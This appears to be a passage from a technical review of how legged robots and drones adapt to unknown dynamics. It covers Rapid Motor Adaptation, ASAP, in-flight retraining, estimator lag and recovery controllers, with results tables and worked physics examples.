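Kumar and colleagues compared the full method with the same policy without its adaptation network, usually over five trials per task. If a method failed drastically, they stopped after two trials to protect the robot. With adaptation, the A1 stepped down 15 centimeters in 80% of trials and crossed foam and a mattress every time. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90% of runs.

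Without adaptation, the success rate dropped substantially, but the robot mostly stalled instead of falling. With more than 8 kilograms on its back, it could not move forward but rarely fell. A stalled robot fails its task but does not necessarily break a limit, so the difference in success rates overstates how much adaptation improved safety. The manufacturer's own controller sagged as the load increased and eventually fell.

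The team ran a broader comparison in simulation, with 3,000 runs per method:

| Policy | Success | Time before a fall, as a share of the run | Ground impact (relative measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% | 0.86 | 3.90 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 0.85 | 4.27 |
| Domain randomization only | 62.4% | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Estimated physical parameters | 56.5% | 0.74 | 4.03 |
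| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its adaptation network | 52.1% | 0.75 | 4.55 |

Without its estimates, the adaptive policy did worse than one trained with ordinary randomization. A policy that learns to rely on an estimate can therefore have less margin for error when the estimate is missing or wrong. Adaptation kept the simulated robot upright longer than randomization did, but it didn't soften the robot's footfalls.

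The A1 also carried 12 kilograms, twice the largest payload in training and more than twice the advertised limit of 5 kilograms. The paper presents this as a success, but adaptation can keep a robot walking under a load it shouldn't carry. When the team threw a 5-kilogram bag onto the robot's back during a run, the estimate changed, the robot recovered its gait and the knee torque settled at a higher level. The extra torque held the robot up, but the paper doesn't compare it with the rated torque of the motors or gears.

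### ASAP on the Unitree G1

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) retrained policies in a corrected simulator so that a G1 humanoid could copy athletic movements from videos of people. They first trained a policy in simulation to follow a movement, then ran it on the robot while motion-capture cameras and onboard sensors recorded the result. When they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently from the real one.

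A second network learned to remove that difference by changing the commands that the simulator received:

s′ = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Here, s is the robot's state, a is the policy's command, f is the original simulator, and Δ is the learned correction. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so a command makes the simulated robot jump while the real one stays on the ground. The correction learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot stays on the ground too. The team then froze the correction and retrained the policy in this altered simulator. The finished policy runs on the real robot without the correction, because the real motors already have the weakness the correction imitates.

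Correcting the commands can account for errors that no simulator parameter covers, but the correction could also overfit. In tests that moved policies between simulators, Gao and colleagues compared this method with a network that corrected the predicted state directly. On the hardest movements in one simulator, policies retrained with state correction succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 100% for command correction.

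On the real G1, they measured two movements before and after retraining:

| Movement | Error measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | Position in the room | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm | 18% |
| Kick | Position relative to the robot's base | 43.5 mm | 40.1 mm | 8% |
| One-legged celebration | Position in the room | 159 mm | 112 mm | 30% |
| One-legged celebration | Position relative to the robot's base | 55.3 mm | 47.5 mm | 14% |

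The correction was not trained on the celebration, so the improvement on that movement is the better evidence that the correction generalizes. The maximum reduction claimed in the paper's conclusion, 52.7%, is much larger than the reduction in any of these position errors. The original policy was the only baseline in the hardware comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether system identification would have done as well.

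The full correction covered 23 joints and needed more than 400 recorded clips, but the fast movements quickly overheated the joint motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The team settled for 100 clips and a correction for only the four ankle joints, chosen partly because they contain a linkage that is hard to model. Tests between simulators had also shown a large mismatch at the knees, which the ankle correction could not fix directly.

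The policies used to make these recordings were trained with penalties for exceeding limits on joint angle, speed and torque, but not temperature. As with the Go2, the motors overheated after training that left out their temperature limit. The retrained policies followed the movements more closely, but tracking error doesn't show whether the motors ran cooler.

### Retraining and estimation in flight

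Small drones can adapt faster because their basic dynamics are simple to simulate. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) runs three processes at once: one flies the drone, one learns the difference between measured and predicted acceleration, and one retrains the policy in a simulator corrected for that difference. The simulator is differentiable, meaning software can calculate directly how a small change in the policy would change the reward. This takes far less computation than trial and error.

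On a real drone following a set path, two updates over 10 seconds of flight compensated for a large error in the model. Hovering tests compared the retrained policy with DATT, a policy that receives an estimate of the disturbance but never changes its weights. Both were accurate to about a centimeter under small disturbances. Under a large one, the error was 1.23 meters with no adaptation, 23 centimeters with DATT, and 10.5 centimeters with the retrained policy. Pan and colleagues measured these errors after the drone had settled, but a drone that starts more than a meter from its target could hit a wall before the first update takes effect.

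*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop that raised a drone's peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 meters per second in about 100 seconds of flight. In a separate inspection task with strong wind, two minutes of learning cut the completion time by 42%. Drag that grows with the square of speed would be about 13 times as large at 7.3 meters per second as at 2.0, so recordings from the first flights are of little use for predicting the last ones. The system therefore raises the speed in stages and collects new data at each.

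A policy can exploit errors in a learned model just as it exploits errors in a simulator. To limit this, Ren and colleagues start every simulated run from the drone's latest measured state and keep the runs short, so errors have less time to build up. A barrier function, a penalty that rises steeply near a limit, restrains the increase in speed. The drone's commands ended up close to the largest that its low-level controller accepts. The maximum turning-rate command is a software setting rather than a hardware limit, so reaching it doesn't necessarily mean the motors are saturated.

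Other drones adapt without retraining the policy. *MAVEN* (2026) infers a summary of the dynamics from recent flight. A single policy flew the same seven-waypoint course three times with different masses, without landing in between, and kept flying after a loss of thrust that simulated damage. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a controller that plans with a neural model of the drone and updates 100 numbers during flight, about 1% of the size of the network. With a payload that added 35% to the drone's mass, adaptation improved position tracking by 21% on a figure-eight and 26% on a circle. Better tracking helps a drone keep its distance from obstacles, though a better average doesn't rule out a brief, large error just after the load changes.

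### Limits crossed before the estimate settles

An estimator needs evidence of a change before it can respond, and the evidence may be the start of a fall. Suppose a quadruped steps from a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 onto oil with a coefficient of 0.2, and falls within 0.3 seconds. (The A1 is about 35 centimeters tall, and an object dropped from that height lands in 0.27 seconds.) A simple estimator averages 50 readings from the last 0.5 seconds. When the robot hits the ground, 30 readings come from the oil and 20 from the dry floor, so the estimate is

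0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

This is more than twice the true value. The estimate would reach 0.2 only 0.2 seconds after the fall.

The robot also needs time to act. If it takes 0.15 seconds to put a foot down in a new place, the correction has to begin within 0.15 seconds of the first slip. By then, only 15 of the 50 readings come from the oil, and the estimate is still 0.62. A foot that carries 60 newtons can push sideways with at most 12 newtons on the oil, but a policy that relies on the estimate might try to push with 37 newtons. With only ten updates per second, the policy may be using an even older value.

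A trained network can react sooner than this average by giving recent readings more weight. The policy also receives the body's tilt and joint angles directly, so it can start to correct the motion before the estimate changes. The A1's 90% success rate on oil shows that a 0.5-second window doesn't make a fall inevitable. Still, in the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, the slip disturbed the robot's gait first and the estimate changed in response. A shorter window would make a simple average respond faster but also make it more sensitive to sensor noise.

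### Wrong estimates outside the training range

An adaptation network produces an estimate even in conditions that were absent from its training, usually without any measure of confidence. The A1's training varied motor strength between 90% and 110% of normal and payload between 0 and 6 kilograms. If heat reduces motor strength to 70%, the body sags much as it would under a load, so the network may produce the estimate for a heavy payload. If the policy responds with larger torque commands, the motors heat up more and weaken further.

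An inaccurate estimate doesn't always lead to a bad command, however. Yu and colleagues tested a policy that swings up a pole and balances it on a cart. In training, the poles were at most 0.8 meters long and carried at most 1 kilogram at the tip. With poles up to 1.4 meters long and weights up to 1.9 kilograms, the policy did significantly better with estimated values than with true ones. They suggest that the estimator varied its output over time and so switched the policy between behaviors it had already learned. The A1 also succeeded outside its training range, with 12 kilograms, but DATT had a larger error under a strong disturbance. Success just outside the training range therefore doesn't guarantee success farther out, and engineers have to test those conditions separately.

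### Informative motion and damage

Data that reveal a robot's dynamics often come from motion that strains it. To swing a joint of inertia I back and forth by an angle A at Ω radians per second, a motor needs a peak torque of

τ = IAΩ²

Swinging a joint with an inertia of 0.2 kg·m² by 0.2 radians to either side takes a peak torque of 6.3 newton-meters at two swings per second and 39.5 at five. The faster motion makes the inertia easier to distinguish from friction and noise, but it heats the motor's windings 39 times as much, because heat grows with the square of torque. Some quantities, such as ground friction, can be observed only at the limit, when a foot slips.

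The harshest motion isn't always worth using. On the real K1 humanoid, the motion that Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues designed for identification improved predictions only slightly more than ordinary commands did.

Recording even ordinary walking data can be risky if the robot has no suitable gait for the terrain. Kumar and colleagues argue that collecting even three to five minutes of data may be impractical because repeated falls could seriously damage the robot. Training the adaptation network in simulation avoids that risk, but the network's estimates then depend on the simulator's physics.

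### Recovery policies near a limit

A recovery policy takes over when the robot's measured state gets too close to a limit, so it can act before an estimator has identified the cause. In the example with oil, suppose the slip makes the body roll with an angular acceleration of 20 rad/s². If the recovery policy takes over at a roll rate of 0.5 rad/s, it does so after 25 milliseconds, which leaves most of the 0.3 seconds. The robot still has to push against the same oily floor, so acting early doesn't guarantee a recovery.

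In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used that threshold on a real A1 as it learned new gaits. Their recovery controller also took over if the body tilted more than 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 0.5 meters per second, or was at a height below 20 centimeters or above 30 centimeters. The learning policy received a penalty for each step under the recovery controller, which discouraged it from relying on that controller.

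| Task on the real A1 | Training data | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving walk | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to nearly 0% |
| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round of training |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | From about 82.5% to 67.5% |

The exact number of falls in the balancing task comes from *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a Google blog post about the experiment. The policy for that task was first trained in simulation, while the other two learned from scratch on the robot. These are good results for policies that were still learning, although the balancing result depended mostly on the recovery controller. The study counted falls, so it doesn't show whether sudden foot placements during a recovery overloaded a leg.

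Yang and colleagues found that a conventional predictive controller, tuned in simulation, was better at rescuing the real robot than a learned recovery policy. They think the controller may have had a smaller sim-to-real gap because it had fewer adjustable settings. They also had to adjust the thresholds on the real robot while it ran a random policy, so setting up the protection carried some risk.

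The number of falls also depends on when the recovery controller returns control to the learning policy. In simulation, it did so only if a simple model of the robot predicted that the policy would stay clear of the thresholds. Without this prediction, the robot fell 551 times while training on the narrow-footed walk. Predicting 0.16 seconds ahead reduced the number to 335, and 0.32 seconds to 204. The real A1 lacked the computing power for this check, so its recovery controller ran for one second each time. Tighter thresholds also reduced falls in simulation, from 335 to 275 at the strictest setting, but they cut the reward by more than half because the learning policy had less freedom to explore.

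Recovery can fail, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in simulation. With its method, a simulated Go1 had 21 times fewer falls during training than with a standard learning algorithm, and a simpler robot had 255 times fewer. On another simulated robot, Ant, 8.7% of interventions still ended in a fall. At that rate, a robot that often needs rescuing will fall regularly.

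The method compares rewards only for commands that the policy chose, so the policy gets no credit for the recovery controller's commands. It also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller's commands from successful rescues. The robot's results in training still depend on both the policy and the recovery controller, and Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery controller stays active after training. An engineer who removes it has to retest the policy.
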